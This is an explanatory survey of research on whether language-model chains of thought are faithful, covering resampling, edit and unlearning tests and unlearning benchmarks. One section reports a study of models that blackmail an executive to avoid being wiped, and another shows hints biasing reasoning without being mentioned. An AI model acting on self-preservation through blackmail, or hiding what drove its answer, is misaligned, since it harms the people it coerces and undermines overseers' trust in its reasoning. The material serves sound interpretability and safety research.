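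Counterfactual importance only requires the next sentence to differ from the deleted one, so the model can still return to the deleted idea two sentences later. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) gives two examples from a maths competition, in which the experimenters kept the first 75% of a solution and had the model write the rest again. The model continued the correct solution with much the same reasoning and reached the same answer, and it continued the flawed one with similarly mistaken reasoning.

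Macar and colleagues measure this persistence as resilience. They cut the chain at a sentence, sample a continuation, and search it for the sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one. If the match is close enough, they cut the chain there and sample again. Resilience is the number of rounds before a continuation contains no close match.

They also define a stricter score, which they call counterfactual++ importance. It uses only continuations in which the idea never comes back:

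$$\text{importance++}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\,\|\,p(A)\,\big]$$

The following invented counts for the binary-digits problem show how far the two scores can differ. The deleted sentence is the plan to convert to decimal.

| Continuations | Number | Answer 19 | Answer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan kept | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Plan cut, next sentence restates it | 20 | 18 | 2 |
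| Plan cut, idea returns later | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Plan cut, idea never returns | 20 | 4 | 16 |

Ordinary importance leaves out the 20 continuations that immediately restate the plan. Of the other 80, 58 (72.5%) reach the right answer, compared with 90% when the plan is kept, so the divergence is 0.12. The stricter score uses only the last row, where 20% are right. Its divergence is 1.36, about eleven times as high, because it excludes the continuations in which the model recovers the plan.

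The stricter score also has a weakness. Continuations end up in the last row because of what else the model wrote, not because the experimenter assigned them there. For example, the model might drop the conversion only when an early mistake has made 20 look certain. The mistake would then explain many of the wrong answers, but they would be counted in the score as effects of the missing plan. Cutting the chain again each time the idea returns should reduce this problem, because it rewrites chains that a simple filter would discard.

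### The blackmail study

Macar and colleagues applied both scores to a scenario that Lynch and colleagues designed at Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a company. Alex learns from the emails that Kyle Johnson, the new head of technology, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair.

The experimenters used four reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Nemotron Ultra and two from the Qwen family. For each model, they collected 20 chains that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Another model sorted the sentences by function and labeled each continuation by whether it ended in blackmail.

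Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove in all four models, disappearing after only about one to four rounds. Their importance on the stricter score was about 0.001 to 0.003, which is a shift of two to four percentage points if half of the continuations would otherwise have ended in blackmail. Sampling error alone would produce an average divergence of about 0.01 between two sets of 100 continuations with the same 50% blackmail rate, so these scores show no detectable effect. Adding self-preservation sentences to the chains also had almost no effect.

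Planning sentences scored higher, partly because of how the stricter score is calculated. It keeps only chains that never mention a plan to blackmail anyone, and such chains can hardly end in blackmail, so it selects for other outcomes. The low score for self-preservation statements is more informative, because the same selection would have raised it if those statements regularly accompanied blackmail.

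Self-preservation may still play a part in the behaviour. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about it are rationalisations after the fact, but they call the result a null finding and say it is not definitive, because the model's internal representations may differ from its text. They still consider the result suggestive. They argue that a model in a complicated situation has to write down its goals to reason with them, so a goal that makes no difference to the behaviour when written down is probably not driving it.

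That argument is weaker here than it would be for a long calculation, because the model doesn't have to work out the motive. The prompt contains the emails about the wipe and an instruction to consider what the model's situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Deleting "My primary goal is survival" leaves all of this in place. The study therefore supports the claim that, given this prompt, writing or omitting such sentences makes little difference. Testing the motive itself would require changing the prompt. For example, Kyle could threaten a project Alex works on rather than Alex itself. If blackmail remained just as common, survival would be a poor explanation for it.

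### On-policy and handwritten edits

Earlier researchers often tested chains of thought by inserting sentences they had written themselves. Such text is off-policy, meaning the model would be unlikely to write it at that point. To get an on-policy expression of doubt, one the model might plausibly have written there, Macar and colleagues sampled many next sentences from the model and kept those that expressed doubt.

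They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern, alternatives and similar thoughts into reasoning chains heading for blackmail or whistleblowing. Sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context barely changed how often the models went on to blackmail or whistleblow. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, and for some kinds of sentence the behaviour disappeared.

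The immediate effects on the reasoning were less clear. A judge compared the text just before and after each insertion and recorded whether the model ignored the inserted text, acknowledged it, or changed its plan.

| Task | Ignored: handwritten | Ignored: on-policy | Plan changed: handwritten | Plan changed: on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% | 78.5% | 87.4% |
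| Maths problems | 9.2% | 32.3% | 64.7% | 55.1% |

The pattern reversed on maths problems, where the models ignored on-policy sentences more often than handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

A model's next token depends only on the text so far, so a sentence has the same effect whether the model or a person wrote it. The difference in effect between on-policy and handwritten sentences must therefore come from their wording. One on-policy sentence, "However, that's speculative", followed a far-fetched idea about getting Kyle's passcode. A typical handwritten sentence, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could go anywhere and is easy to ignore. So a weak effect from a handwritten edit may mean only that the sentence did not fit, and is little evidence about whether doubt at that point could have changed the outcome.

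### Redundant chains and "decorative" steps

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) tried four interventions on single reasoning steps in maths problems: deleting the step, replacing it with filler, paraphrasing it, and averaging its activations over other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none of these meaningfully affected whether the model could give the right answer. They attribute this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps.

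They then deleted many steps from the same chain. They first removed any step that gave the answer away and cut each chain at the point where the model could already answer. Then they deleted steps one at a time as long as the model still answered correctly and the remaining text was still reasonably probable. Between 18% and 31% of the steps remained, depending on the model and dataset. The models usually failed these problems without reasoning, so the chain as a whole mattered even though few individual steps did. Deleting steps in random order left almost as few, 22% to 33%, which suggests that a chain may contain several small sets of steps that are each enough to reach the correct answer.

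Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, interpret similar results very differently. They deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and asked for the answer again without letting the model rewrite its reasoning. When GPT-5.4 classified film reviews as positive or negative, deleting a sentence changed the answer 0.1% of the time, and they call such reasoning decorative.

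They acknowledge that redundant lines of reasoning would look decorative even if the model used all of them, but they reject this explanation for GPT-5.4. They argue that if a model has $k$ independent lines of reasoning, each enough for the answer, deleting one step can change the answer at most $1/k$ of the time. A rate of 0.1% then implies $k \le 1{,}000$. They mistakenly read this as showing that GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 lines of reasoning to judge a film review, which they dismiss as absurd. But $k = 2$ also satisfies the inequality. With two independent lines, deleting any one step leaves the other line intact, so the answer should never change.

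The test also left the review in the prompt, so a model could classify it without using any of the reasoning. The word "decorative" describes unused reasoning better than it describes redundancy within the chain, but deleting one sentence can't show which of the two is present.

Some high scores are also doubtful. Basu and Chakraborty single out OpenAI's o4-mini as a genuine reasoner because deleting a sentence from its reasoning about a review changed its answer 88% of the time. But when they gave it the review and only one sentence of reasoning, it reproduced its original answer just 1.6% of the time. Random guessing between "positive" and "negative" would match it about 50% of the time, so many of the replies were probably missing or unreadable.

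### Swapping in a step with a known alternative

Researchers can also use an interchange intervention, which replaces a written step with a known alternative, and check whether the model gives the answer that the alternative implies. This is a more specific test than deletion, because disrupting the reasoning in general is unlikely to produce that particular answer.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, did this with chains of invented facts. Suppose the prompt says that Dax's friend is Wug, Wug's teacher is Blick and Fep's teacher is Toma, and asks for the teacher of Dax's friend. The model writes "Wug" as its first step and answers "Blick". In a separate run, the experimenters change the prompt so that the model writes "Fep" as its first step, and save the activations from that step. They then insert those activations at the same step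 of the original run. If the model uses what it wrote, it should now answer "Toma".

When the experimenters swapped activations within a reasoning step, Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases. It did so in only 11.3% of cases when they put the same activations at a random position outside the step. Editing the written word instead of the activations produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave the predicted answer in 54.8% of cases after activation swaps, and its rate fell from 68.4% on questions with two steps to 29.7% on questions with six.

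Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how faithful the reasoning is. But their swap may just be a weaker intervention. It replaces the activations at only one layer, so later tokens can still get information about the original word from the layers below. Even swapping the activations of the relevant fact in the prompt, which they treat as the method's upper limit, gave the predicted answer only 83% of the time. Their strong result is the contrast with random positions, which shows that the content of the step can control the answer. It doesn't show that the model needs the written step, since a model can follow a swapped step and still be able to answer without one.

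The results are less favourable when a model can bypass what it wrote. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 models fill in a structure, such as a marking rubric or a trace of a program's variables, and then give an answer that follows from it by a fixed rule. They then edited the structure, with only one answer consistent with each edited version. On three of the four datasets, the share of cases in which the answer matched the structure both before and after the edit was on average 18 to 23 percentage points lower than the share in which it matched before the edit. On program traces, the largest Qwen model's answers matched its own trace 74% of the time, but matched both before and after an edit only 16% of the time. The model may have worked out the result directly from the program.

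Somov and colleagues mostly found that models followed edits that spoiled a correct structure more readily than edits that repaired a wrong one. This is evidence against the explanation that models ignore false edits mainly because they are correcting mistakes. However, the repairs came from questions the models had already got wrong, which were probably harder, and this might also explain the difference. The paper concludes that the structures are "influential context rather than stable causal mediators". When an external tool computed the final answer from the structure, most of the failure to follow edits disappeared.

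### Text that influences an answer without describing its cause

These experiments all test whether the written text influences the answer, not whether the text describes how the model reached that answer. A model could work out a sum internally and then write an accurate account of how it did so, and deleting the account would not change the answer. Text can also strongly influence an answer while leaving out the reason the model wrote that text.

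Macar and colleagues demonstrated the latter with hints. They gave multiple-choice questions to another version of DeepSeek-R1, along with a professor's opinion favouring a wrong answer. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of that answer by more than 10 percentage points, and for each picked a chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then cut each chain after every sentence in turn, added the part before the cut to the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations.

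The model gave the hinted answer more often as the piece of reasoning got longer, and the rise was usually gradual. The text therefore still carried the bias after the hint was removed, although no single sentence was an obvious lie. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint affects which facts the model recalls and whether it has second thoughts. With a hint, the models wrote "Wait" 30% less often.

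The experimenters chose chains that had ended in the hinted answer, and any chain arguing for an answer will make that answer more likely, whatever prompted the chain. A useful control would transplant chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If the two sets had similar effects, the hint would mainly make such chains more common without changing how they work.

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, avoid the variation between samples by keeping one response fixed. They measure how adding a suggestion to the prompt changes the model's next-token probabilities at each position in that response. They then train a module to reproduce the change by editing activations, and use the module to find where the suggestion affects the response, even if the reasoning never mentions it.

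Macar and colleagues tested a more practical case, in which Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates whose CVs were identical except for names suggesting a Black woman or a White man. Reasoning of this kind almost never mentions race or gender. In a statistical analysis without resampling, differences in the kinds of sentence the model wrote accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in its decisions, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs. A reader of one of these chains would see remarks about seniority and relevant skills, which may well have affected the decision, but would not see that the candidate's name had made some of those remarks more likely.

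## Unlearning a reasoning step to test whether the model relied on it

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* that deleting a sentence from a model's chain of thought doesn't show whether the model relied on what the sentence says. If someone deletes "metal conducts electricity", the fact is still stored in the model's weights from training, and the model can use it without writing it down. Inserting a mistake can also mislead, because the model may follow the mistake instead of the reasoning it would otherwise have used.

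"Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps" distinguishes contextual from parametric faithfulness. A chain of thought is contextually faithful if the model's answer depends on the written text. It is parametrically faithful if the text matches the knowledge that the model draws from its weights, or parameters, to reach its answer. To test parametric faithfulness, an experimenter has to change the weights.

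Some evidence suggests that deleting text can even give the reverse of the right result. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared human judgments of whether each chain was faithful with a score that measures how much deleting a step changes the probability of the answer. Among chains with correct answers, the score ranked a faithful chain above an after-the-fact rationalisation only 33% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that has really solved a problem can probably work out the answer again without the deleted step. Human judgments are an imperfect standard, but the reversal also appeared in chains labelled experimentally, using hints.

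### How the method works

The method is called FUR, for Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and have it write a chain of thought.
2. Split the chain into sentences.
3. Train a copy of the model for five rounds to make one sentence less likely, given the question and the sentences before it.
4. Ask the altered copy for the answer directly, with no written reasoning, and compare it with the original model's direct answer.
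5. Repeat with a fresh copy for every other sentence.

Asking for a direct answer keeps the written chain from influencing the result. Step 3 uses negative preference optimisation, an unlearning method that minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(s \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the altered and original models give to sentence $s$ after text $x$, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If $r$ is the ratio of the two probabilities, the pressure to lower the sentence's log-probability is $2r^\beta/(1 + r^\beta)$. This equals 1 at the start and shrinks as the sentence becomes less likely, so the training eases off instead of pushing without limit. A second term penalises the copy for changing its predictions on four steps from other chains.

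Tutek and colleagues changed only the second weight matrix in each MLP block, because earlier research had found that these matrices store facts. They also trained only on content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers. When they trained on every word, the models often lost the ability to write out reasoning.

Let $y$ be the original model's direct answer and $y^{(i)*}$ the answer after unlearning sentence $i$. The hard score is 1 if unlearning any sentence changes the answer, and 0 otherwise:

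$$\text{ff}_{\text{hard}} = \mathbb{1}\big[\text{there is an } i \text{ such that } y^{(i)*} \neq y\big]$$

The soft score measures how much probability the original answer loses when the model unlearns one sentence:

$$\text{ff}_{\text{soft}}^{(i)} = p(y \mid M) - p(y \mid M^{(i)*})$$

where $M$ is the original model and $M^{(i)*}$ the altered copy. One test question asks whether the rapper Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The sentences in this table paraphrase a chain that a model wrote, but the probabilities are invented.

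| Sentence unlearned | Probability of "No" | Soft score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | |
| Skill at rapping doesn't imply skill at maths | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| His lyrics are mostly storytelling and social commentary | 0.85 | $-0.05$ |
| Rhyming about numbers is not the same as solving problems | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Unlearning the last sentence changes the answer to "Yes", so the hard score for the whole chain is 1. That sentence also has the highest soft score. If the probability of "No" had fallen from 0.95 to 0.55, the soft score would again be 0.40, but the hard score would be 0.

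### How often the answers changed

Tutek and colleagues tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on up to 250 questions from each of four datasets. ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA cover school science, StrategyQA questions require combining several facts, and the fourth is about sports. They counted only questions that the model answered the same way with and without written reasoning.

They used two main controls. Efficacy is the relative fall in the unlearned sentence's length-normalised probability:

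$$\text{efficacy} = 1 - \frac{q_{\text{after}}}{q_{\text{before}}}$$

where $q_{\text{before}}$ is that probability in the original model and $q_{\text{after}}$ is the same probability in the altered copy.

Specificity is the share of 20 other questions from the same dataset on which the model's answer stays the same. The training strength for each model and dataset was the one with the highest efficacy that kept specificity at about 95% or more. Average efficacy ranged from 19% to 72%, and specificity from 95% to 99.5%. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

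The first number in each cell of the table is the percentage of chains for which unlearning at least one sentence changed the answer. The second is the percentage for which inserting a mistake into the written chain changed the answer.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenbookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 40 / 16 | 44 / 18 | 29 / 30 | 31 / 32 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 64 / 31 | 69 / 46 | 65 / 65 | 71 / 48 |
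| Mistral-7B | 40 / 32 | 60 / 36 | 45 / 37 | 48 / 30 |
| Phi-3-mini | 39 / 28 | 46 / 38 | 54 / 52 | 22 / 50 |

In 12 of the 16 cases, unlearning changed the answer more often than adding mistakes to the text did. Tutek and colleagues suggest that editing text may therefore underestimate faithfulness. But the two percentages have no common scale, since stronger unlearning would change more answers, and more serious mistakes probably would too.

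Tutek and colleagues also had the altered models write new chains of thought, and asked GPT-4o-mini whether the old and new chains supported different answers. The chains did so in 67% to 94% of cases, which the researchers take as evidence that unlearning had a deep effect. However, they had selected cases in which the altered model gave a new answer both directly and after reasoning. A chain that leads to a new answer will usually support it, so the percentages would be high even if the model chose the answer first and then justified it.

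In a further study, 15 graduate students rated a total of 100 sentences for how well each supported the model's answer. Their ratings correlated with the soft score at 0.15, or 0.27 without the sentences whose removal had made the answer more likely. Tutek and colleagues conclude that the steps a model relies on are often not the ones people find convincing. That may be true, but the correlation would also be low if the soft score were a poor measure of what the model relies on.

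### The lower-bound argument

Tutek and colleagues give three possible explanations for an unchanged answer: the unlearning failed, the model had another valid way to reach the answer, or the chain was unfaithful. A changed answer identifies a faithful chain, but the test misses some faithful chains, so they call the hard score a lower bound on faithfulness.

The efficacy figures make failed unlearning a serious possibility. After training, the average sentence kept between 28% and 81% of its original length-normalised probability. Tutek and colleagues did not aim for zero because that would probably have damaged the model's fluency. But a model can become less likely to write a particular sentence and still store the fact it states, perhaps expressing it in other words. Efficacy measures only the change in the probability of the wording, so it cannot establish whether unlearning ever removes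 the knowledge.

The score is a lower bound on the number of faithful chains only if every change of answer comes from unlearning a faithful step, an assumption that Tutek and colleagues state. Suppose unlearning changes the answer for 40 chains out of 100, but 15 of those changes are side effects of the training. Then only 25 chains have evidence of faithfulness, and the true number of faithful chains could be below 40.

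FUR also uses only questions that the model answers the same way with and without written reasoning. This excludes problems that the model can solve only by writing out its reasoning, where the text matters most. For the remaining questions, FUR tests whether the chain describes the knowledge behind an answer the model can give without it, not whether the written chain produced the answer.

### Other reasons for a changed answer

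The hard score counts a chain as faithful if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer, so each sentence is another chance for the answer to change by accident. If unlearning an irrelevant sentence changed the answer 3% of the time, independently for each sentence, a chain of eight such sentences would count as faithful $1 - 0.97^8 = 22\%$ of the time, which is as high as the lowest figure in the table.

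General damage of this kind can't explain most of the results, however. Unlearning a single sentence changed the answer to its own question 8% to 32% of the time. In every combination of model and dataset, this was at least three times as often as it changed the answers to the 20 other questions. (The comparison is slightly generous to FUR, because the specificity figures also average over the earlier, milder rounds of training.)

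The training could still damage the model mainly on the question being tested. It lowers the sentence's probability in the context of that question and its answer options, so it may disrupt related facts or how the model processes the question. Testing the model on the 20 other questions would reveal little of this damage.

The unlearned sentence may also contain the answer. Chains often end with a statement such as "the correct answer is closed", and training a model to make that sentence less likely may directly make it less likely to choose "closed". In one example from Tutek and colleagues, a sentence that lowered the answer's probability when unlearned just stated the prediction. Since a single changed answer is enough for a hard score of 1, a chain could pass because of its conclusion even if the model used none of the reasoning before it. Excluding sentences that name the chosen option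 from the score would address this.

Tutek and colleagues varied the training strength on samples of 30 questions and found a correlation of about 0.93 between efficacy and the hard score, which they take as evidence that the chains are generally faithful. But stronger training also does more damage to the model overall. For LLaMA-3.2-3B on OpenbookQA, raising the strength tenfold increased the hard score from 23% to 97%, while specificity fell from 99% to 71%. The evidence is better for the same model on ARC-Challenge, where a threefold increase raised the hard score from 30% to 77% and left specificity almost unchanged, at about 97%. This suggests that the training can affect the question specifically, but not that the effect comes from losing the knowledge in the sentence.

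### Comparison with tests based on mentioning hints

In the usual hint test, a chain counts as unfaithful if the model switches to the answer suggested by a hint, such as a professor's opinion, without mentioning the hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (December 2025), Zaman and Srivastava applied FUR to chains that had failed this test, using three small models, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint. The totals below sum their counts across datasets and hints.

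| Model | Chains that failed the hint test | Chains FUR could evaluate | Answer changed after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 745 | 400 | 304 (76%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 2,503 | 122 | 94 (77%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4,570 | 3,155 | 809 (26%) |

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that a chain can leave out a hint and still be faithful, because any written account of a model's computation has to leave things out. The result for Llama-3-8B covers only 5% of the chains that failed the hint test, largely because many of the others were empty or degenerate. Results also varied widely between settings. For example, none of Gemma's 83 chains with the professor's hint on StrategyQA counted as faithful under FUR.

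The two tests check different properties, so they don't contradict each other. In Luo and colleagues' terms, the hint test checks whether an explanation is complete, while FUR checks something closer to whether it is sound. A chain that passes FUR can still omit the hint, so it may not help someone looking for the hint's influence.

Hinted chains also make FUR results harder to interpret, because they often argue for something false. In one example, a model first said correctly that a computer needs a closed electrical path. With a hint in favour of "open", it wrote that the path must be unobstructed and therefore open. If unlearning that conclusion changed the answer, the training would probably have made the model less likely to choose "open" and weakened the effect of the hint. It would be odd to describe this as a loss of knowledge the model relied on.

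Zaman and Srivastava also varied the training strength for Gemma. At the highest setting, the hard score reached 100% on all three datasets, but the model also changed its answers to 58–69% of the other questions. A high hard score therefore means little without the specificity figure.

### Training for one kind of faithfulness

If contextual and parametric tests measure related properties, training a model to do better on one should improve its score on the other. In May 2026, Sun, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They sampled 40 chains of thought per question from three models and scored them with one test. They then trained each model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer it to the worst, and measured its scores on the other tests. Their parametric score was the share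 of sentences in a chain that changed the answer when the model unlearned them. The main contextual tests cut the chain short, paraphrased it, replaced it with filler or inserted a mistake.

Training on one of these four contextual scores raised the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases. On OpenbookQA, training on the filler test raised it by an average of 0.040, almost as much as the 0.048 from training on the parametric score itself. Training on the parametric score usually raised the contextual scores too, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the parametric score is the more reliable target.

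Their counts don't clearly support this preference. For the same four contextual tests, training on the parametric score led to gains in 36 of 44 cases (82%), compared with 83% in the other direction. The 44 cases exclude one training run, on the grounds that it performed exceptionally poorly. All four contextual scores fell in that run, so including it lowers the figure to 36 of 48 (75%). The count for the other direction still includes the corresponding runs.

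The scores may also rise together without measuring the same thing. Sun and colleagues listed the 20 chains that gained most on each test, and the parametric list shared only one to three chains with each contextual list. Chains that gained on the parametric score often became more explicit about how a given fact supported an option. The text may have come closer to what the model used, or more sentences may have named the chosen option, which would make the answer easier to change by unlearning any one of them.

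FUR is also slow. Sun and colleagues report that it takes about 20 minutes per question on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 0.04 seconds for cutting a reasoning chain short. They consider it a poor fit for maths and code because unlearning a number or an operator can disrupt unrelated calculations that use the same symbol.

They did not try to establish whether any of the tests is valid, since nobody knows the true reasoning behind an ordinary answer. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created cases where the reasoning should be known. They made one copy of a model treat Berlin as the capital of France and another treat London as the capital. Both copies should say that Paris is not the capital, but for different reasons, so a valid test should give each copy's own reason the higher score. All seven tests they examined often failed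 to beat random choice. They did not examine FUR, which would need cases where the false belief is in the model's weights. Their main experiments put the false fact in the prompt, where unlearning would not remove it.

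## Unlearning benchmarks and whether the knowledge is gone

Unlearning a single reasoning step makes a model less likely to write that step, but the weights may still store the fact it states. Unlearning benchmarks have the same problem with whole books or fields of knowledge. A low score on the targeted material may mean that the knowledge is gone, that the model still has it but no longer expresses it, or that unlearning has damaged the model in general.

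### What the benchmarks remove and measure

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark *TOFU* by having GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They trained language models on all 4,000 pairs, which were the models' only source of information about these fictional authors. They then used four unlearning methods to try to remove what the models had learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. They also trained a reference model on only the remaining authors.

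For each question $q$ about a removed author, they compare the probabilities of five wrong answers with that of a reworded right answer $\tilde{a}$:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{w} P(w \mid q)^{1/|w|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

where $w$ runs over the wrong answers and the exponents adjust for length. If the adjusted probabilities are 0.6 for the right answer and 0.3 on average for the wrong ones, the ratio is 0.5. A model that can't tell them apart scores about 1. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's, and its p-value serves as the score for forgetting.

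A high p-value means the test found no clear difference between the two models, which is weaker than showing they are the same. A high p-value is also easier to get with the 40 questions used for two authors than with the 400 used for twenty. Even so, no method reached the usual threshold of 0.05 when removing two authors. Some methods reached it when removing more authors, but the resulting models were unusable.

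*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests methods for removing either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books from a model. It measures whether the model can still continue the removed text word for word, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. It also tests whether the model keeps its other knowledge, including after larger removals and repeated requests. As in TOFU, the unlearned model should match a model trained without the removed material. Retraining on masked inputs was a problem because the new model replaced the one being explained, but here the new model is the standard for comparison.

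The following scores for the news articles measure how much a model's text overlaps with the correct text, from 0 to 100. Gradient ascent trains a model to make the removed text less likely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which FUR also uses, is gentler.

| Model | Continuing removed articles | Questions about removed articles | Questions about kept articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
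| Trained without the removed articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on kept articles | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| NPO, with training on kept articles | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |

The reference model scores 33.1 on questions about the removed articles, which it never saw, because a guess can share words with the right answer. Gradient ascent alone scores 0 on these questions, which is a sign of damage, and it also scores 0 on questions about the articles the model should have kept. When gradient ascent is combined with training on the kept articles, the model scores close to the reference on the removed articles but loses half its score on the kept ones. The NPO model in the last row has almost stopped reproducing the removed articles but still answers many questions about them.

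Unlearning that goes too far can also reveal what someone tried to remove. Lee and colleagues tested how well the probabilities a model assigns to text distinguish removed articles from articles it never saw. With the second version of gradient ascent, the removed articles stood out because the model assigned them abnormally low probabilities.

WMDP has no such reference model. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote about 4,000 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. They tested unlearning only on biosecurity and cybersecurity, comparing each unlearned model's score with the original model's and with the 25% expected from random guessing. Their method pushes a model's activations on hazardous texts towards those of a model with novice-level knowledge. It lowered the score of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter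 model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on biosecurity and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity. Zephyr's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

A model that lacked only the hazardous knowledge might score higher than about 25%, because it could use ordinary biology to rule out some options. The unlearning also removed much of Zephyr's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, so the model may have lost more than the hazardous knowledge.

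Li and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from the model's activations. The probe did only slightly better than chance, which they took as evidence that the method had not just hidden the knowledge. But a linear probe can miss knowledge stored in a more complicated form, or knowledge that the model no longer retrieves when given the question.

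The two benchmarks with a proper reference are therefore also more artificial. Their models learned the material in a short round of training just before the unlearning, whereas the knowledge WMDP tests is spread through a model's original training data. A method that removes knowledge of an invented author may not work on knowledge of a field of biology.

### The relearning test and its control

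A relearning test briefly retrains an unlearned model and measures how much of the supposedly removed knowledge returns. If the knowledge is still in the weights, a little retraining may make the model express it again. The test questions have to cover different facts from the retraining data, otherwise the model could learn the answers during retraining.

Even when the test questions are separate from the retraining data, retraining can teach the model the form of the answers, or facts that make the answers easier to guess. The test therefore also needs a control model that never had the knowledge and goes through the same retraining.

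Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such a control in *PrivUn*. They trained one language model on news articles and personal details from the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence, and the control on the news alone. When asked directly, the original model gave the right detail 14.53% of the time, the control 0.02%, and a model unlearned with NPO 0.49%. After the same brief retraining, the original reached 60.60%, the control 13.14% and the NPO model about 57%.

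The control's rise to 13.14% may reflect guessing, since many company email addresses follow a pattern. The original model's rise is also informative. It had stored far more than it gave in answer to direct questions, so its score before retraining is the wrong standard for measuring recovery. A better measure compares all three models after the same amount of retraining $t$:

$$R(t) = \frac{U(t) - C(t)}{O(t) - C(t)}$$

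where $U$, $C$ and $O$ are the scores of the unlearned model, the control and the original. For the NPO model on the details it was trained to forget, this is $(56.83 - 13.14)/(60.60 - 13.14) = 0.92$. Retraining restored 92% of the original model's advantage over a model that had never seen the emails.

Some other comparisons in *PrivUn* are harder to interpret. A model unlearned with RMU, a method that pushes activations on the removed material towards a random direction, recovered only 18.32% of the details. But it had more than three times as many rounds of retraining as the control, so part of its lead over the control's 13.14% may be new learning. Its score on questions about the news articles it was supposed to keep had also fallen from 27.35 to 8.35, so its low recovery may be partly due to damage to the model.

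### Learning curves for the three states

Suppose three unlearned models all score close to chance on a four-option test. The invented curves below show their accuracy before retraining and after 10 and 100 steps, alongside curves for the original model and the control.

| Model | Before | 10 steps | 100 steps | $R(100)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 71% | 72% | 1 |
| Control, never had the knowledge | 30% | 32% | 42% | 0 |
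| Knowledge gone | 30% | 32% | 42% | 0 |
| Knowledge present but not expressed | 30% | 63% | 71% | 0.97 |
| Model damaged in general | 25% | 25% | 28% | $-0.47$ |

The control shows that a model gains 12 points by learning the material for the first time, and that the damaged model can't learn even that much. Without the control, the 12-point gain of the model that has lost the knowledge could look like partial recovery, and the damaged model, which gains only 3 points, would appear to have forgotten most thoroughly.

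The speed of recovery matters as well as the final score, because with enough retraining every working model would learn the material and reach the same score. The test is most informative early in retraining, when the model with hidden knowledge is already at 63% and the control is at 32%.

### Equal forgetting scores, different recovery

Retraining can reveal a difference between two unlearning methods that otherwise look equally good. In May 2026, Xiao, Xu and colleagues compared unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They divided the material into parts that shared as little information as possible, unlearned all of it, then retrained on 80% and tested on the other 20%.

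On the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, the original model scored 57.6%. One unlearning method lowered this to 27.3% and another to 25.9%. After retraining, the model unlearned with the first method scored 55.8%, while the other reached only 31.6%. The second model did better on general knowledge, with 64.7% against 61.8%, so overall damage probably doesn't explain why it recovered less.

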